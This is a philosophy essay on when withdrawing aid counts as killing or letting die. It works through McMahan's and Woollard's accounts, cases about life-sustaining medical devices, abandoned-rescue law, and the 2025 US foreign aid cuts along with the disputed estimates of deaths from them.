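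McMahan applies the same idea to a version of the wallet case in which the poor man succeeds in snatching the wallet. If the owner tackles him as he runs off, she lets him be poor. If she finds the wallet under his bed many months later, it seems more reasonable to say that she makes him poor. If she recovers everything after he has lived as a rich man for a couple of years, she clearly makes him poor. By then he would have stayed rich even if she had died, whereas the guest in the mansion was never rich independently of his host. The thief's possession does not become stable on any particular day, and McMahan does not suggest one.

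On McMahan's account, the aquarium owner who takes his fish out of the water merely lets them die, and stable possession does not obviously change this. McMahan does not return to the case in his reply to Persson and Savulescu. A defender of the account could say that the fish possess their water stably, but a tank usually needs its owner to clean and refill it. It might be better to admit that the clause gives the wrong result here. Woollard's account probably avoids this result. We assume that fish have water, just as we assume that people have air, so someone who lifts a fish out of the water does harm, whoever owns the water.

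Woollard accepts much more of the general charge than McMahan does. In her account, ownership is a moral notion from the start, because it consists of rights over a thing. Blair explains that, on this view, a car does not really belong to someone who has to check who else needs it before driving to work. But owning something does not settle what anyone may do. Woollard thinks that a passer-by must rescue a drowning child even if doing so breaks his arm, though the arm is his own. She therefore avoids the circle, because she can decide whether Bob would do harm by taking the car without first knowing whether he may take it. Her distinction is still open to the complaint that it is partly moral, but she has little reason to avoid that.

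The drawback is that people who disagree about property will also disagree about who did harm. Woollard mentions the objection that property rights give nobody a special claim to a car in an emergency, and says that her book answers it. The drowning child case already gives part of an answer. Bob may have a duty to leave his car where it is, if he loses little by leaving it, but that duty doesn't make the car Victor's. Someone who thinks that ownership lapses when a life is at stake, however, will see no difference in kind between the two versions of Drive-Away.

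### The hangman's trapdoor

Gallows, the case of the man on the trapdoor, is also awkward for the ownership clause. If the hangman owns the trapdoor, the clause seems to imply that the hanging is a case of letting die.

If the hangman also put the noose round the man's neck, McMahan can say that the hangman is a killer because he created the danger. A case in which someone else created the danger tests the clause better. Suppose kidnappers leave a man bound and noosed on a trapdoor in a warehouse, and the warehouse's owner opens the trapdoor to get something from the cellar. It would be very strange to say that the owner merely stopped helping the man.

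Samuel Rickless counts removing a safety net as allowing harm, but he replies that Gallows is not such a case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks no threat is under way until the trapdoor opens, so whoever opens it starts the harmful sequence. McMahan can say something similar, because he holds in *The Ethics of Killing* that an agent lets someone die only if the person already faced some risk of death independently of anything the agent might do. This works well for the ordinary hangman but is less convincing in the warehouse, since the kidnappers have surely put the man in danger already.

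McMahan can give a better reply by appealing to stable possession. If the owner of the warehouse had died in the night, the trapdoor would still have held the man up, just as the thief would still have been rich. A person standing on someone else's floor is not continually receiving aid from the owner, and anyone who opens the floor beneath him does harm. The 2002 wording therefore needs a limit, because a person's life can depend on another's property even when the owner is not engaged in saving him.

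Woollard has to reach the result another way, since the trapdoor does not belong to the victim. She can point out that people take for granted that a floor will stay in place. But Blair's worry about common practices applies here too, because a trapdoor on a scaffold is meant to open. Again, the account gives the right answer only if we consider what the man was entitled to count on.

### Shared, donated, paid-for and public resources

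A completed gift is a fairly simple case, because whether taking it back does harm depends more on who owns it now than on who first supplied it. If a donor buys a respirator for a patient and later wheels it away, he does harm because he is taking her property. If he gave it to a hospital that uses it to treat her, he also does harm by taking it, because the hospital owns the machine and has authorised that use.

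McMahan's and Woollard's accounts can differ when the aid was lent or promised. McMahan says that the woman with the mansion merely stops shielding her guest, despite her promise to his mother. If she had made the promise to the guest himself, he would arguably have had a claim to the house that did not rest on need. Woollard would then have reason to say that she does harm by turning him out early, while McMahan would still see him as living on his host's resources. So they may disagree about whether a withdrawal that breaks an agreement with the recipient does harm, even if both condemn it.

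The same is true of aid the recipient pays for. Suppose a clinic rents a respirator to a patient and switches it off halfway through a month she has already paid for. The machine and the electricity are the clinic's, so on a plain reading of McMahan's clause the clinic lets her die, though very wrongly. But one could equally say that their use properly belongs to her until the month ends, and McMahan's wording doesn't settle the point. Woollard's account more clearly implies that the clinic does harm, because payment gives the patient a claim that doesn't rest on need. Once the paid period has ended, both accounts allow the clinic to say that it has merely stopped helping, though stopping may still be indefensible. If an insurer was paying, the answer is uncertain again, because the patient may have a claim against the insurer for money but none to the machine.

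Joint ownership raises a further difficulty when the victim is one of the owners. If three neighbours buy a dialysis machine together, and two of them sell it while the third still depends on it, the sellers withdraw aid that the victim helped to provide. Woollard's account seems to count this as doing harm, because the victim had a claim to the machine as a part-owner. But if the three had agreed at the start that a majority could sell, it is unclear whether she kept any claim that the sale could violate.

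With public money, it is often easier to identify the provider than to decide whether the recipients have a claim. McMahan thinks that a doctor who ends life support begun by a colleague on an earlier shift continues the colleague's agency, because both act as the physician in charge. An incoming minister who ends a predecessor's programme presumably stands in the same relation to the predecessor. A hospital's authority over its own supplies also seems clear enough. In 1993 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, authorised the removal of a feeding tube from Tony Bland, a patient in a persistent vegetative state, which they regarded as letting him die. Persson and Savulescu reject this view because removing a tube, unlike leaving an empty food bag unreplaced, causes a change. Under the ownership clause the two are alike, because the hospital had to keep supplying the food, and any taxes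 Bland may once have paid hardly gave him ownership of the tube.

State benefits are harder to classify. A retired worker who has paid contributions for forty years has a claim to her pension that doesn't rest on need, while a destitute man gets emergency relief because he needs it. If the government stops both payments and both people starve, Woollard's account seems to imply that it does harm to the pensioner and merely allows harm to the man on relief. One could reply that a law granting relief gives the man a legal claim too, and that his need only explains why the legislature passed it. But then it is unclear whether that claim survives if the legislature repeals the law. Woollard faces a similar question about rich countries that negotiate trade agreements unfavourable to poor ones. She says their conduct will look more like doing harm if the poor have a claim to the lost protection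 that doesn't rest on need, and more like allowing harm if the rich countries have such a claim. Deciding between these descriptions requires a theory of what states owe and to whom, which neither McMahan's clause nor Woollard's contains.

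## Deciding whether the aid can continue without its provider

Once it is clear who provides the aid, McMahan's test is whether it would keep working if that provider did nothing more. Two of his cases are easy. The repaired pipe needed nothing more from the man who sealed it, but the dike held only while the boy kept his finger in the crack. Much of the aid that keeps people alive falls between these cases. The most detailed arguments about such aid come from medicine, because a hospital may keep one patient alive with a machine beside the bed and another with a machine inside the chest.

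In most of the medical cases, the patient has asked the doctor to switch the device off. The dispute is therefore about whether the doctor kills the patient, which many doctors believe they must never do, or lets the patient die of the disease. It is rarely about whether the doctor wrongs the patient.

### From the ventilator to the transplanted heart

A ventilator breathes for a patient who cannot. The hospital supplies the machine, the electricity and the oxygen, and its nurses have to watch the patient day and night.

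A left ventricular assist device, or heart pump, sits inside the chest and helps a failing heart push blood round the body. A cable powers it from outside the body, so patients have to keep its batteries charged. A specialist clinic deals with infections, clots and faults. According to *When Technology Meets Its Limits*, such a pump can give well-chosen patients five to seven more years.

A pacemaker prompts the heart to beat and runs on its own sealed battery. The patient does not have to do anything, but a clinic checks the device from time to time and eventually replaces it. Portig, Hofacker and colleagues point out in *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* (2024) that changing its settings takes special equipment that differs by manufacturer.

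A transplanted heart needs no battery or settings. It lives on the patient's blood and repairs itself as other tissue does. But unless it came from an identical twin, the patient has to take drugs to stop the immune system from destroying it.

| Aid | Power | Upkeep and skill | If the provider disappeared tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | The hospital's supply | Constant nursing | It would fail the patient as soon as anything needed attention |
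| Heart pump | Batteries that the patient charges | A specialist clinic | It would run until something broke, clotted or became infected |
| Pacemaker | A sealed battery | Occasional checks, and eventually a new device | It would run until the battery gave out, perhaps years later |
| Transplanted heart | The patient's own blood | Drugs against rejection | It would last until some time after the drugs ran out |

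The last column suggests that asking how long the aid would last without its provider, and on whose resources, is better than asking whether it would continue. Hardly any aid would continue forever, and even a ventilator might run through the night. The ventilator would still be using the hospital's resources, whereas the pacemaker would run for its remaining years on a battery that the hospital handed over long ago and could not give to anyone else.

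### Has the device become the patient's own?

Some people think that implanting a device completes the treatment. Bronner (2016), in *The Total Artificial Heart and the Dilemma of Deactivation*, considers this argument and quotes Andrew McGee: once the pacemaker is in place, "the doctor's acts are complete". If that is right, switching it off disables something that now belongs to the patient, much as unsealing the pipe does, rather than ending a treatment.

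In a related argument, Paola and Walker coined the word "biofixture" for technology that has become part of a person's body. They borrowed the idea from property law, in which a fixture is something so firmly attached to a building that it counts as part of it. They regarded a transplanted heart as a complete biofixture, but an implanted defibrillator, which shocks a dangerously irregular heart back into rhythm, as only a partial one, and so they accepted switching the defibrillator off.

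In *Within You / Without You* (2007), the American physician and ethicist Daniel Sulmasy reports their argument and tries to improve on it. He defines killing as creating a new lethal condition in someone with the intention of causing death. Allowing to die is removing or not giving a treatment for a condition that was already fatal, whatever the intention. These definitions do not mention whether a device is inside the body. But a doctor who stops a transplanted heart with potassium chloride seems to kill just as surely as one who stops a patient's original heart, even though the transplant began as a treatment. Sulmasy therefore needs to say when a treatment becomes part of the patient.

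He rejects three simple answers. The first is the treatment's location. A surgeon could properly remove a hormone implant for prostate cancer on request, but most would refuse to remove a skin graft, even though the implant lies under the skin and the graft on the surface. The second is how long the treatment has lasted. A man who has depended on a ventilator for thirty years since catching polio may decide he has had enough, and his request is, if anything, easier to accept than one made after a week. The third is whether the treatment runs continuously. People with very different ethical views accept that a patient may stop dialysis, which is intermittent.

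McMahan's thief no longer depended on the owner after a couple of years, when the stolen money had become stably his. The man on the ventilator needs the hospital as much in the thirtieth year as in the first, so the thief's case does not show that time matters in his.

Sulmasy's own answer has two steps. First, he separates treatments that help the body restore its own balance, such as drugs for fever, from those that take over a function the body has lost. He calls the first kind regulative and the second constitutive. He counts defibrillators as regulative, and regulative treatments never become part of the patient. Second, he divides constitutive treatments into substitutes and replacements. A replacement supplies the lost function in roughly the way the healthy body did. He lists six other signs of a replacement: it responds to changes in the body or its surroundings, can grow and repair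 itself, needs no outside energy or supplies, needs no expert to control it, is compatible with the immune system, and is physically integrated into the body.

In diabetes, for example, insulin injections are a substitute, and a doctor may stop them when a patient is close to death from cancer and finds the needles a burden. On Sulmasy's view, if the same patient had received a transplant of insulin-producing cells, a doctor who poisoned those cells would be doing the same thing as destroying the cells of a healthy person.

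Sulmasy offers this as a provisional guide and admits that the line will not always be clear. A pacemaker lacks several of his signs, since it cannot repair itself, its battery runs down and a specialist has to program it. But it is constitutive, so the reason he gives for defibrillators does not cover it. His signs also mix two things, which matters when they are used outside medicine. Self-repair and independence from outside supplies and experts bear directly on McMahan's question, because they show whether the aid still needs somebody. Compatibility with the immune system shows only whether the aid has become part of a body. The seal on a pipe, for example, can be self-sustaining without any of the marks of living tissue.

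Many doctors, however, regard an implanted device as continuing treatment. Bronner cites a consensus statement in which seven professional and health organisations recognise no ethical or legal distinction between treatment inside the body and treatment outside it. He adds that the doctor's work continues after the operation, because the clinic keeps checking and adjusting the device. Between visits, he says, the pacemaker is still carrying out the doctor's intention to treat the patient.

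The second half of this reply would also count the working of a transplanted kidney as treatment, since the kidney carries out a surgeon's intention too. Bronner agrees that it is not treatment. The point about check-ups is better, but it holds only where the aid would fail without them. If the man who sealed the pipe comes back every spring to look at a repair that would have held anyway, his visits do not turn it into continuing help. They would if the seal leaked whenever he failed to tighten it. A pacemaker needs its clinic in this sense only now and then, which is why both descriptions of it sound plausible.

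### What clinicians are willing to switch off

In January 2022 Portig and colleagues wrote to all 288 German hospital cardiology departments they could identify, and 137 hospitals sent back 247 questionnaires. Of the cardiologists who replied, 84% thought it possible and correct to switch off a pacemaker at a patient's request. They were much less willing to do so when the researchers described three patients who had no adequate heartbeat without the device.

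- An 85-year-old man, who had had his pacemaker for twenty years, was expected to die within days. 61% would switch it off.
- A 60-year-old woman with advanced pancreatic cancer, who had had hers for two years, had about three months to live. 28% would switch it off.
- A 75-year-old man, who had had his for five years, was in reasonable health but had written that he did not want technical devices to keep him alive once he reached 75. 14% would switch it off.

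The cardiologists were readiest to switch off the pacemaker that had been in place longest. They were more likely thinking about how much life the patient would lose than about whether the pacemaker was a completed treatment, since the device and the patient's dependence on it were the same in each case. Of the 182 who refused in the third case, 125 said they would feel responsible for the patient's immediate death. Only one of the 247 cited the pacemaker being an integral part of the body as a reason for refusing such requests. The replies are weak evidence of what happens on wards, because they come from doctors who chose to answer and concern imaginary patients.

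Clinicians show similar unease about switching off heart pumps, although the pumps plainly depend on outside power. In a 2025 study by Fried and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Depression and Suicidality in Patients with Left Ventricular Assist Devices*, clinicians considering imaginary patients found switching off a heart pump more ethically complex than stopping dialysis, and were less likely to agree to it. An earlier survey by McIlvennan, Wordingham and colleagues, reported in *Deactivation of Left Ventricular Assist Devices*, drew 391 replies. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Some cardiologists equate LVAD deactivation to physician-assisted suicide*, 60% of the cardiologists thought a patient should be about to die before anyone switched off a pump, against 2% of the hospice and palliative care specialists. Both groups were judging the same machine, so its dependence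 on outside power cannot explain why they disagreed.

### Withholding and withdrawing treatment

Much of this unease looks mistaken under a standard rule in medical ethics, which allows a doctor to withdraw a treatment whenever it would be permissible to withhold it in the same circumstances. Sulmasy gives the example of a patient who is dying painfully of cancer and also has a dangerous heart rhythm. A doctor would be justified in not implanting a defibrillator. If the patient had received one two years earlier, switching it off would seem just as justified. Sulmasy accepts that switching it off feels different, and cites interviews in which patients and cardiologists described implantation as a bridge that nobody could cross back over, but he treats the difference as psychological.

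The rule is sound where the reason for stopping would also have been a reason for not starting, such as a patient's refusal or the fact that a treatment has become useless. When a patient refuses, there is even an argument that withdrawing is more urgent. Stumpf and Rogalski (2021), in *Getting Real About Killing and Allowing to Die*, report Woollard's view that a doctor who keeps treating an unwilling patient does harm by imposing on the patient's body, whereas a doctor who refuses to give a lethal injection only declines to help.

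But the rule does not show that withholding and withdrawing are the same kind of act, and it gives little support to a provider who wants to take aid from someone who still wants it. The man who sealed the pipe may have been free to leave it cracked, but it does not follow that he may unseal it a year later because he wants the material back.

The bioethicists Franklin Miller, Robert Truog and Dan Brock accept that doctors may withdraw treatment, and argue that in doing so they kill. As Bronner sets out their reasoning, a cause is whatever makes the difference to whether something happens. Switching off a ventilator is an act that makes the difference between the patient living and dying, so it causes the death, and to cause a death is to kill. Never starting the ventilator is only an omission, so it lets the patient die.

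This view easily handles Stumpf and Rogalski's case of the greedy nephew who unplugs his relative's life support to inherit sooner. Both he and a doctor who withdraws treatment kill, but the doctor has permission and a good reason. However, the argument depends heavily on the claim that only omissions can let someone die. Never starting treatment also makes the difference between life and death, so making that difference cannot by itself distinguish killing from letting die. And if every act that ends a rescue kills, a donor who phones to cancel her own payment has killed the people it would have fed. Bronner reports that Jensen and McGee, following McMahan, reply that some acts let people die because their effect is that the doctor stops saving the patient. That reply works well for a ventilator, which the hospital must keep running, but less well for a device that would have kept working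 on its own.

Persson and Savulescu make a similar point in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*. They argue that a provider who leaves the machine running lets the patient live. If switching it off is letting the patient die, the provider lets something happen whatever he does, and they think "letting" then makes no sense. McMahan could answer that a hospital that keeps a ventilator going is not merely letting the patient live, since it is using its own resources to save him. Again, this answer is much less convincing for a pacemaker in the middle of its battery's life, because a provider who leaves it alone does nothing further to keep the patient alive.

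### Tony Bland's feeding tube

The same dispute underlies *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), in which the Law Lords allowed doctors to remove Tony Bland's feeding tube, reasoning that it could not improve his condition and was invasive and undignified. They classed the removal as an omission.

The classification matters because the law holds people responsible for the results of an omission only if they had a special duty to act, as Stumpf and Rogalski report, citing the legal writer Merkel. Everyone, however, has a duty not to kill. If removing the tube is an omission, the court only has to ask whether the doctors still had a duty to feed a patient who could not benefit. If it is an act that causes death, the court has to explain why it is not murder.

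Persson and Savulescu think the Law Lords avoided this second problem by misdescribing what happened. They deny that taking out a tube is like not replacing an empty food bag. They grant that a doctor may say "we removed the feeding tube and let him die", but point out that the sentence mentions two things, the first of which was an act. Stumpf and Rogalski are also uncomfortable with the word "omission", since it hides that the treatment had begun. They prefer to speak of removing an obstacle to death.

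The objection is right that removing the tube was an act, but that does not settle whether the doctors did harm. If the staff had gone home and left the tube in place, Bland would have died soon after the last bag of food ran out. Under McMahan's test, removing the tube can therefore still count as allowing his death.

Persson and Savulescu give a harder example, in which someone keeps warm in a shelter during a blizzard by feeding a fire with wood, then walks out and dies of cold. He provided the warmth himself, and the fire needed more from him, so it seems to follow from McMahan's account that he only let himself die. They think he plainly caused his own death, and that he would have let himself die only if he had stayed inside and stopped feeding the fire. Perhaps the best answer is that he gave up two kinds of aid when he walked out. The fire needed more wood from him, but the walls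 would have kept the wind out without his help.

### When stopping creates a new cause of death

In the cases so far, the patient dies of something that was there before the aid began. Persson and Savulescu's case Shock is an exception. A dying man's body has adapted so thoroughly to a drug that he will die of shock if it is stopped. In their full version, the doctors find that the drug has not prolonged his life after all. In a few minutes he will fall into a coma, and he will die of his disease soon afterwards without waking. If the doctors stop the drug now, he will die of shock at the moment when the coma would have begun.

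The drug counts as continuing aid because the machine has to keep supplying it, and the doctors are its providers. On a simple reading of McMahan's test, stopping it would therefore count as letting the patient die, even though the shock is a new cause of death. However, McMahan (1993) also requires that the remover not have caused the need for aid. The doctors didn't cause the disease, but they did cause the need for this drug, so his rule doesn't establish that they merely let the patient die.

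Persson and Savulescu use the case to argue that killing is not always harder to justify than letting die. It would be unreasonable to forbid the doctors to switch off the machine if the patient loses no conscious life as a result, and they ought to switch it off if that would make him even slightly better off. This shows that some killings need little justification. A defender of the doctrine of doing and allowing harm can accept that, because the doctrine is about justifying harms and this patient suffers hardly any harm.

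The new cause of death matters much more if the patient would have lived for two years without treatment. Suppose he takes the drug for a month, his body adapts to it, and the doctors then stop it, and he dies the next day as a result. They have taken from him nearly two years that he would have had if they had never helped. They did more than stop helping, even though the drug had to be supplied every day.

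Bronner uses Shock to argue that a doctor who switches off a total artificial heart kills the patient. A heart pump assists the patient's own heart, but a total artificial heart takes over after surgeons have cut out the failing ventricles. Bronner's imaginary patient, Abe, had a diseased heart that was still keeping him alive on the day of the operation. The disease would have destroyed his heart, but the surgeons destroyed it first. If a doctor later switches off the device, Abe has no heart disease left to die of. One could reply that the operation left him with a new vulnerability, and that the doctor only lets him die of that. Bronner answers that in Shock, too, the treatment made the patient vulnerable, and stopping the treatment still killed him.

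He concludes that doctors must give up either the rule that they may always stop a treatment when a competent patient asks, or the rule that they may never intentionally kill a patient. If they give up the first, withholding and withdrawing treatment are no longer equivalent, because a doctor would be allowed to decline to implant an artificial heart but not to turn one off.

The argument relies on a strict account of what destroyed Abe's heart. If surgeons amputate a gangrenous leg, most people would say that the patient lost his leg because of gangrene. Similarly, one could say that Abe lost his heart, and needs the device, because of heart disease. Even if Bronner is right that switching it off kills, Abe differs from the patient who lost two years. His own heart was failing, so the time he loses is mostly time that the device gave him.

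### A checklist

These questions separate self-sustaining aid from continuing aid, and the last two are for aid that is partly both.

1. If the provider disappeared tonight and nobody took over, how long would the aid go on holding back the harm? Treat it as self-sustaining for that long. An open-weight model running on its users' own computers might go on for years.
2. What power, supplies, repairs and skill would it fail without? Ignore any attention it receives but doesn't need. Do count repairs that only the provider can make, as with research participants whose implants need their manufacturer.
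3. Who bears the cost of those things now? If the recipient owns the device and pays for its upkeep, the provider may be supplying very little.
4. Which part of the aid would the remover end? A clinic that declines to replace a pacemaker when its battery runs out stops helping. If it disables a pacemaker that has seven years left, without the patient's agreement, it takes away seven years that the patient already had. Likewise, someone who stops supplying drugs against rejection stops helping, and someone who poisons the transplanted heart does harm.
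5. What would the recipient suffer or die of, and when, compared with never having had the aid? If stopping brings a new danger, or leaves the recipient worse off than if nobody had helped, the remover does harm to that extent, even where the aid needed constant supply.

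## Deciding whether people came to rely on the aid

McMahan's questions concern the provider and the aid, not what the recipients did once the aid arrived. Suppose a charity sends a village free water by lorry, and over the years the villagers let their own well fill with sand. If the charity stops the deliveries, McMahan's test implies that it merely allows them to go thirsty, because it supplied the water and each delivery required a further contribution from it. But the villagers had a well before the charity came and now have none, so they would be better off if it had never helped.

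Here, people rely on aid if they give up other protection, or become more vulnerable, because of it. McMahan's account partly accounts for such reliance. His 1993 rule applies only if whoever removes the aid did not cause the need for it, and the charity partly caused the villagers' need for its water. But this condition is all-or-nothing, whereas reliance usually explains only part of what people lose when aid stops.

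### A worked example

Suppose a woman with a serious illness takes an old drug that gives her a 30% chance of living another five years. A foundation offers her a free new drug that raises her chance to 95%. To accept it, she gives up her place in the scheme that supplied the old one. A month later, the foundation abruptly stops supplying the new drug. She cannot rejoin the old scheme in time, and her chance falls to 5%.

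| Her situation | Chance of surviving five years | Survivors among 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|
| She stays on the old drug | 30% | 300 |
| She takes the new drug and the supply continues | 95% | 950 |
| She takes the new drug and the supply suddenly stops | 5% | 50 |

She loses 90 percentage points when the foundation stops. Of these, 65 (95 minus 30) are a benefit she would never have had without the foundation, and if it merely stops supplying its own drug, it allows her to lose them. She would have had the other 25 (30 minus 5) if the foundation had never approached her. They came from somebody else's protection, and she lost them because the foundation made an offer and then went back on it. To that extent the foundation harms her, much as if it had got her struck off the old scheme.

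Among 1,000 such patients, 900 fewer survive than if the supply had continued, and 250 of those 900 would have lived if the foundation had never provided aid. Any one family would find it hard to complain because nobody could identify the 250, but the number of deaths is the same.

The split depends on how the foundation stops. If it kept up the supply for six months while patients rejoined the old scheme, their chance would return to 30%, and they would lose the 65 points but not the 25. The split also depends on whether the old scheme would have lasted, since a patient gave up very little by leaving it if it was about to close anyway. If the foundation had told her clearly that it could promise only a month's supply, she took on some of the risk herself, though a desperate patient may not have had much choice.

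### Abandoned rescues in law

In common-law countries, a stranger generally has no legal duty to rescue anyone, so courts have long had to decide whether starting a rescue creates a duty to continue it.

O'Connor (1981) considered the question in *Miller v. Arnal Corp*, an Arizona case decided shortly before she joined the US Supreme Court. A storm had stranded two hikers on a mountain near a ski resort. Their companions walked down for help, and the resort's ski patrol began collecting equipment. The resort's manager then refused to start the chair lift, because he thought it too dangerous in the wind and wanted the patrol to stay with the skiers. County rescuers reached the hikers early the next morning. One had frozen to death, and the other, Miller, lost all his toes and the fingers of one hand. He sued the resort.

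The court followed the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under its rule, a volunteer may normally abandon a rescue at any time, even on a whim or out of dislike. But if the help has left the other person worse off, either by increasing the danger or by leading them to give up other chances of help, the volunteer must stop with reasonable care or carry on until that is possible. Miller lost because nobody had given up other chances of help on his behalf. The patrol had telephoned the county's rescuers almost at once, and the resort had done nothing to delay them.

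Under this rule, the foundation in the worked example would be responsible for the 25 points but free to withdraw the 65. American law also holds people liable for preventing others from carrying out a rescue, and Miller argued that the manager had done this to the patrol. The court replied that the manager and the patrol both acted for one company, which could not interfere with itself. On his first question, McMahan similarly thinks it makes no difference whether a firefighter or his colleague moves the net.

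Suppose someone throws a rope to a drowning man, pulls him halfway to shore and then unreasonably lets go. Nobody else could have saved the man, and he is no worse off than before. The Restatement's drafters were unsure about this case but thought a court might hold the rescuer liable. Miller's lawyers asked the court to turn this possibility into a general rule against abandoning any rescue that would leave someone in serious danger, and it declined.

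According to LawShelf's *Aid In Emergency*, courts in some American states require a rescuer to finish, while courts in others let him stop if the victim is no worse off than if nobody had helped. In its example, a passer-by drags a man with two broken legs off a busy pavement into an empty building, goes to get help and then gives up. The man seems to be worse off, because somebody else would have seen him on the pavement.

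Waisman (2024) argues in *Making Things Worse, Failing to Make Things Better* that volunteers should normally be liable only if they made the danger greater than it would have been without them. He would make an exception for a rescuer who takes charge of someone in an emergency and then acts in bad faith. The exception shows that reliance cannot be the whole explanation, since the man on the rope has neither relied on anything nor lost anything he had before. A defender of McMahan's test could say that the rescuer merely allows the man to drown, but has no acceptable reason for doing so.

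English courts have also asked whether the aid made things worse. In 1940 the House of Lords considered a case in which a public board had repaired a sea wall so badly that a landowner's fields stayed under water for months longer than necessary. The Lords held that the board was not liable because it had not made the flood worse.

### What the United States stopped in 2025

The American cuts to foreign aid raise the same question for millions of people at once. On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an order suspending foreign aid for a 90-day review (Modern Diplomacy, *The $350 Billion Question*, 2026). The programmes affected included PEPFAR, which George W. Bush founded to supply HIV drugs to poor countries. Those drugs keep 20 million people alive, according to Harford's *The many tragedies of ending US aid* (2025).

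The stop was sudden. By 27 January, according to The Nation (2025), the government had in effect ordered clinics to cancel appointments and turn away patients who came for their regular doses. Officials had about three hours' notice before PEPFAR's data systems closed, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in AlterNet's *Trump is sentencing 26 million people to death*. Late on 28 January Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, issued a waiver for life-saving aid, but The Intercept (2025) found that health groups remained unsure whether they could go ahead. The government later cancelled 83% of the programmes run by the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and then closed the agency. The administration's reason, according to WBHM's *Study*, was that USAID had misspent billions and had little to show for it.

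Spending fell by less than the number of cancelled programmes suggests, partly because the government reversed some cancellations and moved some work to other departments. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, found that USAID spending was 23% lower in the 2025 financial year than the year before, and new commitments were 43% lower. It estimates that as many as 3.7 million people may have lost access to HIV drugs in early 2025. Treatment coverage had broadly recovered by the end of September, although clinics were testing fewer people and starting fewer on treatment.

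### How many people died

Elon Musk, who led the cost-cutting drive that dismantled USAID, says the cuts caused "zero point zero" deaths. This is false on any reasonable view. *What to Know About USAID* (Gelineau, 2026) reports that the Associated Press documented deaths linked to the cuts in several countries, including those of children in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia who died after cuts to food programmes. In Malawi, health workers told an *Economist* columnist that ten mothers who died in early 2025 would have reached a clinic if an American-funded ambulance service had not stopped. The columnist accepts that some of them might have died anyway.

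The highest figure in wide use, 14 million deaths by 2030, comes from a 2025 paper in the *Lancet* by Daniella Medeiros Cavalcanti, Lucas de Oliveira Ferreira de Sales and others. They compared death rates in 133 countries between 2001 and 2021 and found that rates were lower where USAID spent more per person. They then projected the effect of losing 83% of the funding in 2025 and possibly all of it afterwards. The *Economist* column, republished by Hindustan Times as *How many people are dying as a result of USAID’s demise?*, objects that the real cuts were much smaller. It also suggests that donors may favour countries with good health systems, where death rates would have fallen anyway.

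Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) disputes the same paper's claim that USAID prevented 92 million deaths over those two decades. The article calculates that about 79 million more people would have died if the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, so the claim credits USAID with more than the whole improvement. The article concedes that the improvement was about 160 million lives after allowing for an ageing population, but the claim would still credit one agency with 58% of it. The article also says that the paper merely correlates two trends, which is less fair, since the paper adjusted for income, education and health care. Even with those adjustments, its method cannot show how much of the improvement the aid caused.

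A 2026 study with a similar design, by da Silva and colleagues in the *Lancet Global Health*, covers aid from all donors. It projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if aid keeps declining as it has, and 22.6 million under much deeper cuts. The i-Base headline *US funding cuts set to drive 23 million excess deaths* attributes the larger number to the United States alone.

Other researchers start from programmes and budgets. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur, writing for the Center for Global Development (2025), multiplied the lives that American aid saves per dollar by the dollars cut. They put the cost of saving a life at $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian aid. They estimated that the fall in spending would cause 500,000 to 1 million deaths in 2025, and that the fall in new commitments would cause 670,000 to 1.6 million a year if it persisted. They assumed that the dollars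 cut would have saved as many lives as the average dollar, although the government gave some priority to life-saving work, and they did not account for other governments filling the gap. They call such estimates guesswork until better data arrive. In April 2026 the centre concluded from the full year's figures that deaths in 2025 were probably much lower than it had forecast, except perhaps in humanitarian emergencies.

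Brooke Nichols of Boston University keeps a tracker of deaths attributed to the aid cuts, which stood at 781,343 in July 2026 according to Reason. Reason calls this a one-year projection, while Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* presents a nearly identical figure as deaths that have already happened. To estimate child deaths from malnutrition, the Boston researchers divided a $160 million nutrition budget by the $150 cost of treating one starving child. The *Economist* columnist objects that most of the money went on preventing malnutrition, and that the programme moved to another department and survived.

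All these estimates are of limited use for judging whether the United States did harm, because they compare the cuts with a world in which the aid went on. They therefore correspond to the full 90 points in the worked example. Finding the part that corresponds to the 25 would require estimating how many of the dead would have lived if the aid had never come, or if they had known in time that it was ending, and none of these researchers has tried to do that.

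### Killing or letting die?

People who defend the cuts often say that refusing to save someone is not killing, and that nobody is owed another person's money. *The Twitter Foreign Aid Madness*, an essay very critical of the cuts, reports their usual argument that if Musk killed people by ending aid, then everyone who could give to an effective charity but doesn't is killing people too. Others ask why the United States should spend billions on foreigners when many Americans are struggling, a question that *Money Saved By Canceling Programs Does Not Immediately Flow* takes up. The ownership clause in McMahan's test supports part of the defenders' case. The money came from American taxpayers and the programmes needed more of it every year, so a government that merely stopped paying would seem to be allowing the deaths rather than killing anyone.

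The psychologist Jonathan Baron disagrees in *Why cutting life-saving foreign aid could look bad* (2025). Money that Congress had already approved would have kept flowing if nobody had acted, so he regards cancelling it as an action. He compares it to pulling the plug on a respirator, and concludes that it "is actively killing some and harming others". But the respirator is a poor example for his purpose, because on McMahan's account a hospital that switches off its own respirator lets the patient die, and only an outsider who does so kills. The comparison shows that a government acts when it ends aid, but a donor who rings her bank to cancel a payment also acts, and that isn't enough to make it killing.

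A better way to defend the comparison is to argue that the people who pulled the plug were outsiders. *The Twitter Foreign Aid Madness* imagines someone who orders an ambulance driver to stop working while a patient is on board, and someone who seizes a hospital by legally dubious means and tells the staff to stop treating people. Congress has power over spending, so the essay argues that Musk may have had no right to end programmes that Congress had funded. If so, McMahan's first question puts him in the position of the nurse who switches off a respirator on her own initiative, and he did harm whatever else is true. If the officials acted within their powers, the United States stopped its own help, as the ski resort did. Part of the moral question therefore depends on a disputed point of constitutional law. (The essay also asks whether the victims would be alive if Musk had never existed,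 but Kagan's king shows why that is a poor test.)

Kelsey Piper, an American journalist who tried to save PEPFAR, argues that a supplier who abruptly stops providing medicine, before people have had a chance to find another source, does something more like killing than letting die. Her argument does not depend on who had authority. She told Patrick McKenzie, in *Prestige media, new media, and the US government, with Kelsey Piper*, that money and supplies for PEPFAR's work stopped almost immediately, even though Rubio was saying that life-saving programmes were safe.

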